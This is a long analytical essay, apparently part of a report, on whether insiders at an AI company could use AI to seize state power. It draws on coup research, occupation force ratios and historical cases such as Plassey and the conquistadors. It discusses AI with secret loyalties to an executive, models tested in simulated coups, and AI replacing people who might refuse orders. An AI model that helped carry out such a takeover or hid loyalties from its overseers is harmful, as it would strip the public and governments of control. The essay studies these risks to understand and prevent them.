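New rulers would need the obedience of others besides the officers in charge of the nuclear arsenal. Tax offices and power stations are useless to them unless people keep running them. A company's insiders might therefore defeat everyone who fought them and still fail because too few people obeyed. The usual reply is that AI could do the work of anyone who refused.

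### Rulers and their guards

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many. Since the governed always have force on their side, he wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government*, their rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrants. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

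Hume thought that even rule by fear depends on opinion. A tyrant's own bodily strength reaches only a short way, so his power must rest on what people think of him, or on what they presume others think. A farmer may obey a ruler he despises because he expects the guards to obey, while each guard expects the same of the other guards. Hume also thought that people become attached to an old government and come to believe it has a right to rule. Executives who seized power would have no such claim, so they would need to rely more on fear and on convincing people that people were better off under them.

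Insiders bring down most dictators who are forced from power. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process. Of the 303 cases where the cause is clear, members of the leader's own circle, government or security forces removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

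The categories overlap somewhat. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania is the standard example of a dictator overthrown by a crowd, but he fell in 1989 only after the army refused to keep using force against the protesters.

Some dictators do escape their allies' control. According to Svolik, the allies' only real defence against a leader who grabs more power is the threat to overthrow him. Because a rebellion might fail, they let small grabs pass, and after several the leader may be too strong to remove. Stalin began as the first among equals and ruled until he died of a stroke, and neither Saddam Hussein nor Muammar Qaddafi was overthrown by his inner circle. These men still needed millions of people to staff their armies and ministries, but no ally could credibly threaten them. The same could happen inside a company, where colleagues might accept each new restriction on who can use the best models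 because none seems worth a fight on its own.

### Why soldiers back coups they dislike

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the most detailed account of how coups succeed. Singh assembled data on 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He combined a game-theory model and statistical tests with close studies of seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

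Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation where each person has a reason to do what others are doing, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and did not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

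Suppose an officer gains one unit by backing a successful coup and loses three by backing a failed one, since he might go to prison. He expects to gain by joining only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75%. If every officer puts it at 80%, they all join and the coup succeeds. At 70%, nobody joins and it fails, even though the weapons and the officers' opinion of the government are the same.

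Coup plotters head for the television station to announce that they have already won. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that they do this because a coup has to appear inevitable. The claim is usually premature, but it can come true if enough unit commanders believe it. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had the top officers on their side and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but they lost because Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had no support.

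Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled their own list of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and other officers in 29%. Like Singh, they think senior officers are better at coordinating a coup and making it look like a settled fact. Senior officers may also wait for better odds. In either case, the head of a technology company has less standing in the army than even a captain. Colonels are not used to taking his orders, and most would find it hard to believe that other colonels would obey him.

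Singh's critics think he leaves too little room for loyalty and belief. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight case studies come from one country. He offers Japan in 1936 as a counterexample. More than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to crush them. After that, nobody who mattered could support them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

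These cases change the theory less than Orbach suggests, because every officer also learned from the emperor's order what the others would do. But they suggest that a legitimate leader who stays alive and can speak to the country is very hard to beat by bluffing. AI could help plotters bluff thousands of officers at once and help the government respond just as quickly.

### Whose refusal would stop the plan?

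People plotting a power grab from inside an AI company depend most on its staff early on. If all the researchers walked out before AI could do their jobs, the plan would stop. A single engineer who refuses to help is much less of a problem, because a manager can give the task to someone else, but one who tells outsiders may be enough to end the plot. Because the plot depends on secrecy, each employee who knows its purpose has something close to a veto, which nobody has in an ordinary project. Employees lose that veto once AI has replaced the researchers.

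Suppliers are fewer, and each has more power. If a company rents its chips, their owner can switch them off. Every data centre also needs electricity, and backup generators would keep it running only until their fuel ran out. A chip maker's refusal would work more slowly, because chips that are already installed keep running for years. If the plotters copied their AI to several providers in several places, no single refusal would be enough to stop them. And a supplier has no reason to refuse a large customer that pays its bills until it knows what its supplies are being used for.

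The plotters need active help from a few military units (or machines that can replace them) and inaction from all the rest. A unit's refusal to join stops them only if they were relying on that unit. A unit that moves against them might stop them, as in Ghana, if it is close enough to arrest them. The wider army matters more if crowds protest, because someone then has to be willing to shoot.

Civil servants can rarely stop a takeover as it happens. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. Davidson and colleagues cite this as an example of how officials can check power by refusing. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public scandal, and Nixon resigned ten months later. New rulers would face the same problem on a larger scale, since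 they would need thousands of officials to collect taxes, pay pensions and run courts. Over months, officials who work slowly or lose files can make a country very hard to govern.

The public is slower still. Singh concluded that demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding, though Turkey is evidence against this. People have more power as workers. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that labour is valuable and that nobody can take it away from people, although a government can lock them up. A general strike would hurt any ruler who lived off the economy, but millions of people would have to stop work at the same time, and each would have to expect the others to join.

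A few well-placed people could therefore stop the plan early by refusing to cooperate, but undoing it later takes a very large number of people, and both groups have to know what they are refusing.

### Workers who obey one person

According to Davidson and colleagues, AI removes the need for many people to cooperate. They accept that even dictators now rely on others, and that this spreads power through society. But AI loyal to one person could replace the soldiers who might refuse to shoot, the officials who might refuse to sign and the workers who might strike. Civil disobedience would then lose most of its force. After the takeover, the ruler could also replace his own supporters and would have nobody left to fear, a position Stalin came near only after years of purges.

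Machines of this kind would also change Singh's game. They would obey whatever the other machines did, so bluffing by either side could not sway them. The plotters would need only enough machines to change what human officers expected. In the earlier example, a visible force that was certain to obey might raise every officer's estimate from 70% to 80%, and the rest of the army would follow.

Plotters could also test in advance whether an AI would help, with less risk than approaching a person. Someone who sounds out a colonel risks arrest if the colonel turns out to be loyal, but an executive could run a copy of a model through a simulated coup thousands of times and delete the record. Davidson and colleagues think that armies are unlikely to buy AI trained for coups, and more likely to buy AI whose training never covered whether to help with one. Such a system's behavior would be hard to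 predict, so anyone who could test it reliably would have a large advantage. The AI would also be easier to fool than a person because it would know only what its operators told it about recent events.

This can happen without anyone intending it at the start. In one of their scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical orders, but managers persuade the company that such refusals would hurt productivity and that obeying the law is enough. The system will then carry out unethical orders that are legal, which may include an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next model.

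For a company's insiders, singular loyalty is useful mainly inside the company, where the chief executive can plausibly demand it. No government would buy robots that openly obeyed the company's chief executive. To control the state's robots, the insiders would have to give them secret loyalties, work with a partner in high office, or have already seized power.

Accomplices also have reason to worry. Anyone who helps a chief executive take power with AI loyal to him can work out that he will not need them afterwards, so the best time to refuse, or to inform on him, is while he still needs their help.

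Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI might change free societies, applies the argument to whole states in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), which gives his own views and not the company's. He describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain. Rulers needed soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run things, and workers whose wages and output they could tax. Autonomous machines might supply the force, data centres the revenue, and AI the administration. Power might then no longer depend on a bargain with society as a whole. People could lose their influence even if they kept voting, because a constitution protects them only if somebody has the strength to enforce it.

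Ball is writing about a long-run danger, and he says only that the bargain may end. His argument also requires all three replacements. A ruler who has robot police but relies on taxes on wages still needs people to work. A ruler who gets plenty of revenue from data centres but has an army of human soldiers still needs to keep the soldiers content. Each replacement would make the bargain worse for ordinary people, but it would not end until the last one.

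### Who would agree to the replacement?

Until AI can replace soldiers and officials, the plotters need their cooperation. This looks like a serious objection, because soldiers and officials would presumably not help a dictator build a robot army to replace them.

People rarely get to decide whether they are replaced. Executives decide how much of a company's research to automate, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Generals and ministers decide what the army buys, and they fear falling behind other countries. Governments may want cheaper and better services. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect a lot of replacement to happen without anyone having to approve of a power grab, or even think of one. Soldiers might welcome a robot that enters a building ahead of them. Hadshar adds that the officials and court staff who might later object could be among those already replaced.

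The plotters may not need anyone to consent to their real plan, but they do need other people to approve a great many ordinary decisions, and they do not control when those decisions are made. Because armed forces are slow to adopt AI, the plotters could have to wait a long time.

It also matters whose AI replaces the workers. If ten companies supply the AI that runs a country's ministries, factories and weapons, no single group would control all of it, even if most human workers were gone. The plotters' own systems would have to fill the important posts or corrupt the systems that filled them, which again requires a large lead.

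Replacing only some workers gives those who remain more leverage, but it also makes them easier to control. Suppose running an electricity grid involves a thousand tasks and machines can do 990 of them. The people who do the other ten can still shut the grid down, and each of them matters more than any worker did before. But ten small groups are easier to bribe, watch or threaten than a large workforce. Hume's emperor was in a similar position, because he could ignore nearly everyone except his few guards but had to worry about them.

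If the plan were exposed while replacement was half finished, this unwitting help could stop. Ministries could cancel contracts, engineers could refuse to install updates, and the army could lock its robots in their depots. How much that helped would depend on whether the people who used to do the work were still around to resume it.

### Winning a fight and ruling afterwards

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that military superiority gives anyone the political results they want. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even a decisive battlefield victory would not solve this problem. The United States had enough military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its preferred form of government. Nuclear powers have often struggled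 against opponents without nuclear weapons. He thinks AI might make matters worse, because people who suspected that a message was AI propaganda would resist harder. He also denies that any wording could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests.

Weisiger is writing about states that conquer other states, and a coup at home would be different. The plotters would speak the language and inherit the tax records, and nationalism would not automatically turn people against them. American voters could also tire of a distant war and force a withdrawal, while a ruler with an army of machines would not face such voters or have to justify soldiers' deaths. Weisiger's claim about persuasion is the hardest to assess, because he is predicting the limits of a technology that does not exist yet. Still, people's distrust of the messages they receive could be a serious problem for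 rulers who came to power through an AI company.

Research on occupations gives some idea of how much force it takes to control a population. RAND analyst James Quinlivan compared the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants in past operations. The last column of this table applies his ratios to the United States, which has about 340 million people.

| Case in Quinlivan (1995), *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | Same ratio in the United States |
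|---|---|---|
| American police in ordinary times | 2.3 | 780,000 |
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 750,000 |
| India's campaign in Punjab | 5.7 | 1.9 million |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | 6.8 million |

The Germans had surrendered, and the constabulary only had to keep public order and control the black market. In Malaya and Northern Ireland, part of the population was fighting the government. The gap between 2 and 20 per thousand is roughly the extra force needed to rule without consent. In the United States, that would mean about six million more soldiers and police, while the armed forces have a little over two million people.

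A coup can take far fewer people than an occupation because the plotters use the old government's authority. A hundred and fifty soldiers could take over Gabon for a few days because they did not have to replace all the police and clerks right away. If American police and officials kept working after a coup, the new rulers would already have what the first row of the table lists. If they refused, the rulers would have to supply it themselves, and perhaps what the last row lists too.

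Iraq shows how far an army depends on local people to reach these numbers. Before the 2003 invasion, Quinlivan calculated that stabilising 25 million Iraqis would take 500,000 foreign troops, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). In February 2007 there were 169,000, of whom 152,000 were American. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* puts the ratio that spring at about 19.1 per thousand people, but only by including American reinforcements and the Iraqi security forces. For 25 million people that is nearly 480,000 soldiers and police, and the foreign troops present in February made up only about a third of them.

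The figure of 20 per thousand is not a fixed rule. Quinlivan offers his cases as illustrations and says that having enough troops is necessary for success but does not guarantee it. An article published by the U.S. Army criticises this kind of comparison for mixing peaceful occupations with counterinsurgencies, which may need very different forces. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that the outcome closely followed the number of government forces per insurgent. Governments that outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won. By that measure, defeating a rebellion of 50,000 Americans might take a little over 500,000 troops, rather than the 6.8 million implied by 20 per thousand.

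Rulers might also avoid most of the burden of keeping control by governing gently. In the future Hadshar describes, elections continue and most people live on generous state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide what matters. People go along because they are getting richer. The rulers would again depend on what Hume called opinion, this time paid for with income from AI. That support would last only while people remained satisfied, or until they had no way to object.

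### Would surveillance and robots change the numbers?

Robots would reduce the force needed because they can work longer hours than people. Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires about four people on 40-hour weeks or two soldiers on 12-hour shifts. One robot could do it alone, apart from charging and repairs. At the ratio used in Malaya, this would cut the force for the United States from 6.8 million people to between 1.6 and 3.4 million robots. That is still far more than anyone can build soon, and each robot would have to be as good as a soldier at searching houses and telling a rebel from a bystander.

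Robots would also reduce the need for rotation. Quinlivan estimated that keeping ten soldiers per thousand people in a city of one million could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, because troops have to go home, rest and retrain. Machines could stay in place, so a small force of them might be able to hold a capital indefinitely. Washington has about 700,000 residents, so even 20 per thousand would be only 14,000 machines.

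The effect of surveillance depends on which theory of occupation is right. If the required force depends on the number of insurgents, finding them early could greatly reduce it. Cameras, phone records and AI that reads everyone's messages might identify a rebel group while it had only twenty members. If the required force depends on the size of the population, surveillance helps less, because most of the force is there to protect people and places. Quinlivan takes this second view. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the Malayan campaign and called it "a dangerous illusion" that each guerrilla ties down a fixed number of troops. But even then, fewer static guards might be needed if attackers knew that the government would identify them.

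The main effect of surveillance may be to prevent people from acting together. A revolt is a coordination game too, in which each person wants to know that the others will join. Singh points out that social media spreads information quickly but privately, whereas a broadcast lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it. If a government censored public calls to strike and arrested the first people to make them, the whole country could oppose it and still wait for somebody else to start.

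Surveillance is much less useful once large numbers of people have openly refused to cooperate. If the staff of a power station stay at home, cameras can identify every one of them, but the rulers still need somebody who can run the power station.

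## What do earlier technological leads show?

Earlier conquerors with better technology than their opponents also needed people to run what they had conquered. Nobody has yet had an AI lead large enough to overpower a government, so evidence about how such a lead might turn into control has to come from other technologies. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, suggest that the closest historical parallel to AI may be the first years of the Cold War. A state held the lead then, but small bands of adventurers held it in Mexico and Peru, and a trading company held it in India.

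### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 American weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. In early 1947, probably none of the American bombs was fully assembled. Each weighed around 10,000 pounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, so only large bombers could carry one.

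American planners did not think this would be enough to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes plans that opened with a quick atomic attack on Soviet industry but still gave the army and navy a large role. One of them, from 1946, needed air bases in Britain, Egypt and India. In 1949 the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, and might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* (Holloway) recounts the war plan that the American chiefs of staff approved in December 1949. They expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe despite the bombing. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944.

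When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its generals still expected years of fighting if they used them, so the monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came twenty months later than his government had planned, but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The American lead in hydrogen weapons was shorter. The United States tested a hydrogen device about 740 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in November 1952, and three years later the Soviet Union showed that it could build such weapons too. Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, so the United States could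 never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

The United States stayed ahead in numbers for much longer, though its lead became harder to use even as it grew by thousands of weapons. By 1962 it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 3,300. But the Soviet Union also had about a hundred long-range and submarine-launched missiles by then, and Holloway notes that neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

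#### Why no attack came

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, on whose work Pimpale draws, called his study of the period *A "Wasting Asset"* because many officials thought the American lead would lose its value if they did not use it. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed the logic of preventive war, which was that if Stalin was as dangerous as Hitler, the time to fight him was while only one side had the bomb. Plotters at an AI company whose rivals were a few months behind would have the same reason to hurry.

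The idea had high-level support. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, the board that evaluated them advised the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent this advice to the White House with the relevant paragraphs marked, and added that the decision was political. *Winged Defiance*, a dissertation on the Air Force in these years, describes a circle of leading generals who drafted plans for a preventive war, pressed civilian leaders to adopt them, and taught the idea to officers at the Air War College, even though it contradicted the policy of two presidents.

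The US government rejected officials' public calls for preventive war. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended one in a 1950 interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. The same summer, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the remark. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 that there were all sorts of moral and political reasons against preventive war.

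It is hard to tell how much of this was restraint. The presidents had moral objections, but their advisers also told them that an atomic attack would start a third world war but could not end it. We therefore can't use the case to predict what people would do with a lead that would let them win quickly and without losing much. We also can't assume that what held back an elected president would hold back a company's executives.

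In theory, the United States could have met Pimpale's stricter test without conquering the Soviet Union. It only had to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb while it went on improving its own, and it could have threatened to bomb any Soviet nuclear plant. But it would have needed to know where the plants were and how far they had got, and the CIA's estimate was wrong by years. It would also have had to threaten every other country that later tried to build a bomb, including allies. An AI company that wanted to stop its rivals from advancing would face a similar problem, since it would have to know about every data centre where someone might be catching up.

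#### What the monopoly extracted

The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin more cooperative, although American diplomats had hoped it would. At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, the Soviet side took a hard line because Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis. The planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, but they were meant to signal to the Soviet Union that the United States might use such bombs to defend Western Europe.

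Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about war and less willing to compromise, in both cases because it feared what the Americans might do. The bomb gave the United States the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, to defend Western Europe. But Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe. In January 1950, when he had only a few bombs, he agreed to help North Korea with its plan to attack the South.

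In the Korean War that followed, a few hundred atomic bombs also proved to be of little use in an ordinary campaign. American officials who studied using them found few good targets in Korea. Bombing Chinese cities would have widened a war they wanted to contain, and America's allies strongly opposed using the bomb at all. When Truman seemed to suggest he might leave the decision to his commander in the field, the British prime minister flew to Washington to seek reassurance.

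### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. If forces this small could bring down empires of many millions, perhaps a few people with good AI could do the same.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo considers it simplistic to assume that an AI starting in one laboratory with few resources could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. His first two counterexamples are Cortés and Pizarro, who were never stronger than the empires they attacked. He also argues that their weapons were not overwhelming. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost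 as good. His third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped to seize ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 from opponents whose technology was much closer to his own.

Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. The conqueror has to seem a better person to rally around than the other claimants and defeat them in battle, but can fight them one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this account, a modest advantage can be enough for a takeover if it lets the conqueror win the first few battles.

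#### Allies, disease and civil war

Historians have become much more doubtful that a few Spaniards made their conquests alone. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), which one of Kokotajlo's readers cited in reply, emphasises that the native peoples of Mexico were divided. Many were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for generations before Cortés arrived, and they had a favoured status under Spanish rule after the conquest.

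Kokotajlo accepts this and puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. He thinks it supports his view, since he believes conquerors work by recruiting allies. But with so many allies, the conquest looks more like a large war among Mexicans in which the side with Spanish help won and the Spaniards then took charge. It is not evidence that 500 men could defeat an empire on their own.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses, and a few months later smallpox reached the city and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler some years before Pizarro arrived. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when the Spaniards seized him.

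How much an epidemic helps invaders depends on what it does to the state. An empire made ten times weaker would still hugely outnumber a few hundred invaders, so their victory would still need explaining. But if the epidemic kills the people who give orders and leaves nobody sure whom to obey, there may be no functioning empire left to defeat. Disease cannot be the full explanation, since it does not account for the Portuguese successes in the Indian Ocean. Still, people plotting a takeover from inside a company could not count on a plague or a civil war disrupting their government, unless they caused one.

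Other expeditions failed. Kokotajlo, when asked about them, guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Those parties didn't lose to empires, because the Americas had no others as large as the Aztec and Inca empires. Still, two famous successes are weak evidence of how often such a gamble succeeds.

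#### What the conquerors controlled

The Spaniards seized treasure and labour almost at once, but governing took much longer. At first they did not speak the local languages. They left many native rulers in place and took over the tribute and forced labour those rulers already demanded. Within a few years some Incas were riding captured horses, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

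Even if plotters need many people's cooperation, those people may not have to share the plotters' goal. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to cooperate fully with the Spanish in destroying the Aztecs, but they had not agreed to the three centuries of Spanish rule that followed. An AI company might similarly find partners by helping an army against a foreign enemy or a politician against a rival, even if none of them wanted the company in charge.

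### A company that conquered states

The English East India Company is the closest example of a private firm taking over states. It received its royal charter in 1600 and was mainly a trading business with fortified posts on the Indian coast for the next century and a half. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive took the town back, and in June 1757 he led about 3,000 men against an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey.

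Most of that army did not fight. Clive had made a secret agreement with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, who wanted the throne, and the richest bankers in Bengal supported the plot. It was nearly exposed when Omichund, a merchant who had carried messages between the conspirators, threatened to tell the ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, unless he received a large share of the treasure. Clive had a second, false version of the treaty drawn up to show Omichund, which promised him his money and carried a forged signature. After the battle Mir Jafar took the throne, his men killed Siraj ud-Daulah, and Omichund learned that he would get nothing.

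Plassey fits the finish-line argument better than the other two cases do. If Omichund had revealed the plot in May, the ruler could have arrested Mir Jafar and perhaps destroyed Clive's small army. By July, everybody in Bengal could know about the plot without endangering the conspirators. But they had reached safety because Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, defected, and better weapons alone could not have achieved that.

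#### A lead in drill, then a lead in credit

The East India Company had a military edge. European armies had learned to move light cannon quickly and to drill infantry to fire in steady volleys, and in the mid-eighteenth century this let small forces defeat much larger ones that relied on cavalry. The edge lasted about a generation. Indian rulers hired European officers, cast modern guns and trained infantry of their own. In 1780 the army of Mysore, which also used iron-cased rockets that the British later copied, destroyed a Company force at Pollilur.

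By then the East India Company had a different advantage. In 1765 the Mughal emperor had granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. With steady revenue it could pay its soldiers on time and repay its loans, so Indian bankers preferred to lend to it rather than to its rivals. William Dalrymple argues in *The Anarchy* (2019) that this access to money, not superior European technology, finally let the Company field the strongest army in India. The Company had used its first lead to gain a second that was harder to copy. Plotters with a few months' lead in AI might likewise hope to use it to gain a longer-lasting advantage.

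The great majority of the Company's soldiers were Indian. Estimates of the army's size in the early nineteenth century run from about 150,000 to 260,000 men. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and British rule collapsed across much of northern India for months. British troops put the rebellion down with the help of other Indian soldiers, many from Punjab, which the Company had conquered less than ten years earlier. British rule survived the loss of most of the Bengal army because these other Indian soldiers were still willing to serve.

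#### The government in London

The East India Company never seriously threatened the British state. In 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament granted one and, with the Regulating Act of 1773, began to supervise how the Company governed. An act of 1784 put the Company's political and military affairs under a board of ministers. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion, the Crown took over the government of India.

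Parliament took a long time to bring the East India Company under control, even though little of what the Company did was secret. The first act to regulate it passed in 1773, sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey, and the act that ended its rule in India passed in 1858. Clive sat in the House of Commons, other members owned Company shares, and many people in Britain were getting rich from its business. Parliament could still act after such a long delay because the Company's army was in India and its soldiers had no reason to attack England, while its directors, its shareholders' money and the courts that enforced its contracts were all in London.

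An AI company has no such distance between itself and its government, but any force it built would also be much closer to the capital.

The British government's control of the East India Company did not restore Indians' independence. Parliament learned what the Company had done and disapproved of some of it, but kept the territory.

Here are the three cases side by side.

| | American nuclear weapons | Mexico and Peru | East India Company |
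|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the lead? | A monopoly on the atomic bomb, but with few bombs | Steel, horses, guns and ships, but very few men | Drill and artillery at first, later credit |
| How long did it last? | Four years; much longer in numbers of weapons | Decades, though opponents partly adapted | About a generation in weapons, longer in finance |
| What control did it bring? | Very little over the Soviet Union | Two empires, at first through local rulers | Most of India, but never Britain |
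| Who had to cooperate? | Presidents, aircrews, and allies with air bases | Native armies and nobles | Indian soldiers, bankers and rulers |

### Why inventors often lose the advantage

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It led the world in using battleships, so it first saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would help battleships find their targets. The American and Japanese navies used them as mobile airfields instead, which changed naval warfare. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this example to illustrate the general claim that the impact of a new technology depends more on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself.

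In his theory, adopting an innovation takes money and causes disruption. The amount of money includes the price of the hardware and depends on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. An armed force will struggle with an innovation that changes what it thinks its main job is, or that lowers the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Forces that already lead the world find it especially hard to argue for such a change. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues much the same about AI. He compared armed forces that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

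People inside an AI company would not have to overcome resistance from senior officers attached to older ways of fighting, but they also lack trained forces. The American and Japanese navies could benefit from the aircraft carrier, a British invention, because they already had ships, crews and pilots. By the same reasoning, an established army that obtained the company's AI, or something close to it, might get more out of it than the company could.

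Horowitz leaves open how quickly military AI will spread. If the useful systems are close to commercial ones, armed forces around the world may soon have them, which would narrow the gaps between countries. If they come out of military research, or need more computing power than most can afford, the first to adopt them will gain more. He deals only with narrow AI, meaning systems built for deliberately limited tasks, so his theory doesn't cover an AI that could design the new organisation and then staff it.

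#### The slow electrification of war

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the whole economy, affect armed forces very differently from new weapons. Steam engines, electricity and computers are examples, and many people count AI as another. Such a technology changes nearly everything armed forces do, including communications and transport. It also makes factories more productive, so the country can build more of every kind of weapon. But most of the benefit comes decades later, because other inventions have to catch up and people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work.

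Electricity is the main example. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not greatly raise the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around a separate motor for each machine. Armed forces took about as long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

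Submarines spread much faster. The first modern one entered service with the US Navy in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. The long delays Ding and Dafoe describe apply to transforming a whole military, which plotters wouldn't need to do. If they used AI to develop one kind of weapon, the submarine would be the better comparison, though thirteen years is still a long time to keep a secret.

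A group with a private AI lead might also choose the wrong weapon. Inventors and journalists around 1900 expected electricity to produce rays that would destroy whole armies, but it changed war mainly through communications. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Pimpale expects AI to produce foreseeable weapons first, but the history of electricity suggests that people are bad at predicting what a general-purpose technology will do in war.

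Ding and Dafoe dispute the idea that general-purpose technologies quickly level the balance of power, because a military needs a wider industry behind it to make full use of them. The Russian navy was a pioneer of radio jamming in its war with Japan in 1904, but Russia had few electrical engineers and a weak electrical industry, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology keep their advantage for longer. Britain, for example, had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was making 30,000 a year by the end of it.

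This favors an AI leader that is a country, but less clearly one that is a company, because the company's government can draw on the same industrial base. The company's greatest advantage is its people. Fiske complained that sailors who became good at electrical work kept leaving the navy for private business. If a government's AI experts had done the same, it would have to hire them back or turn to the company's rivals before it could respond.

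### Would AI break the pattern?

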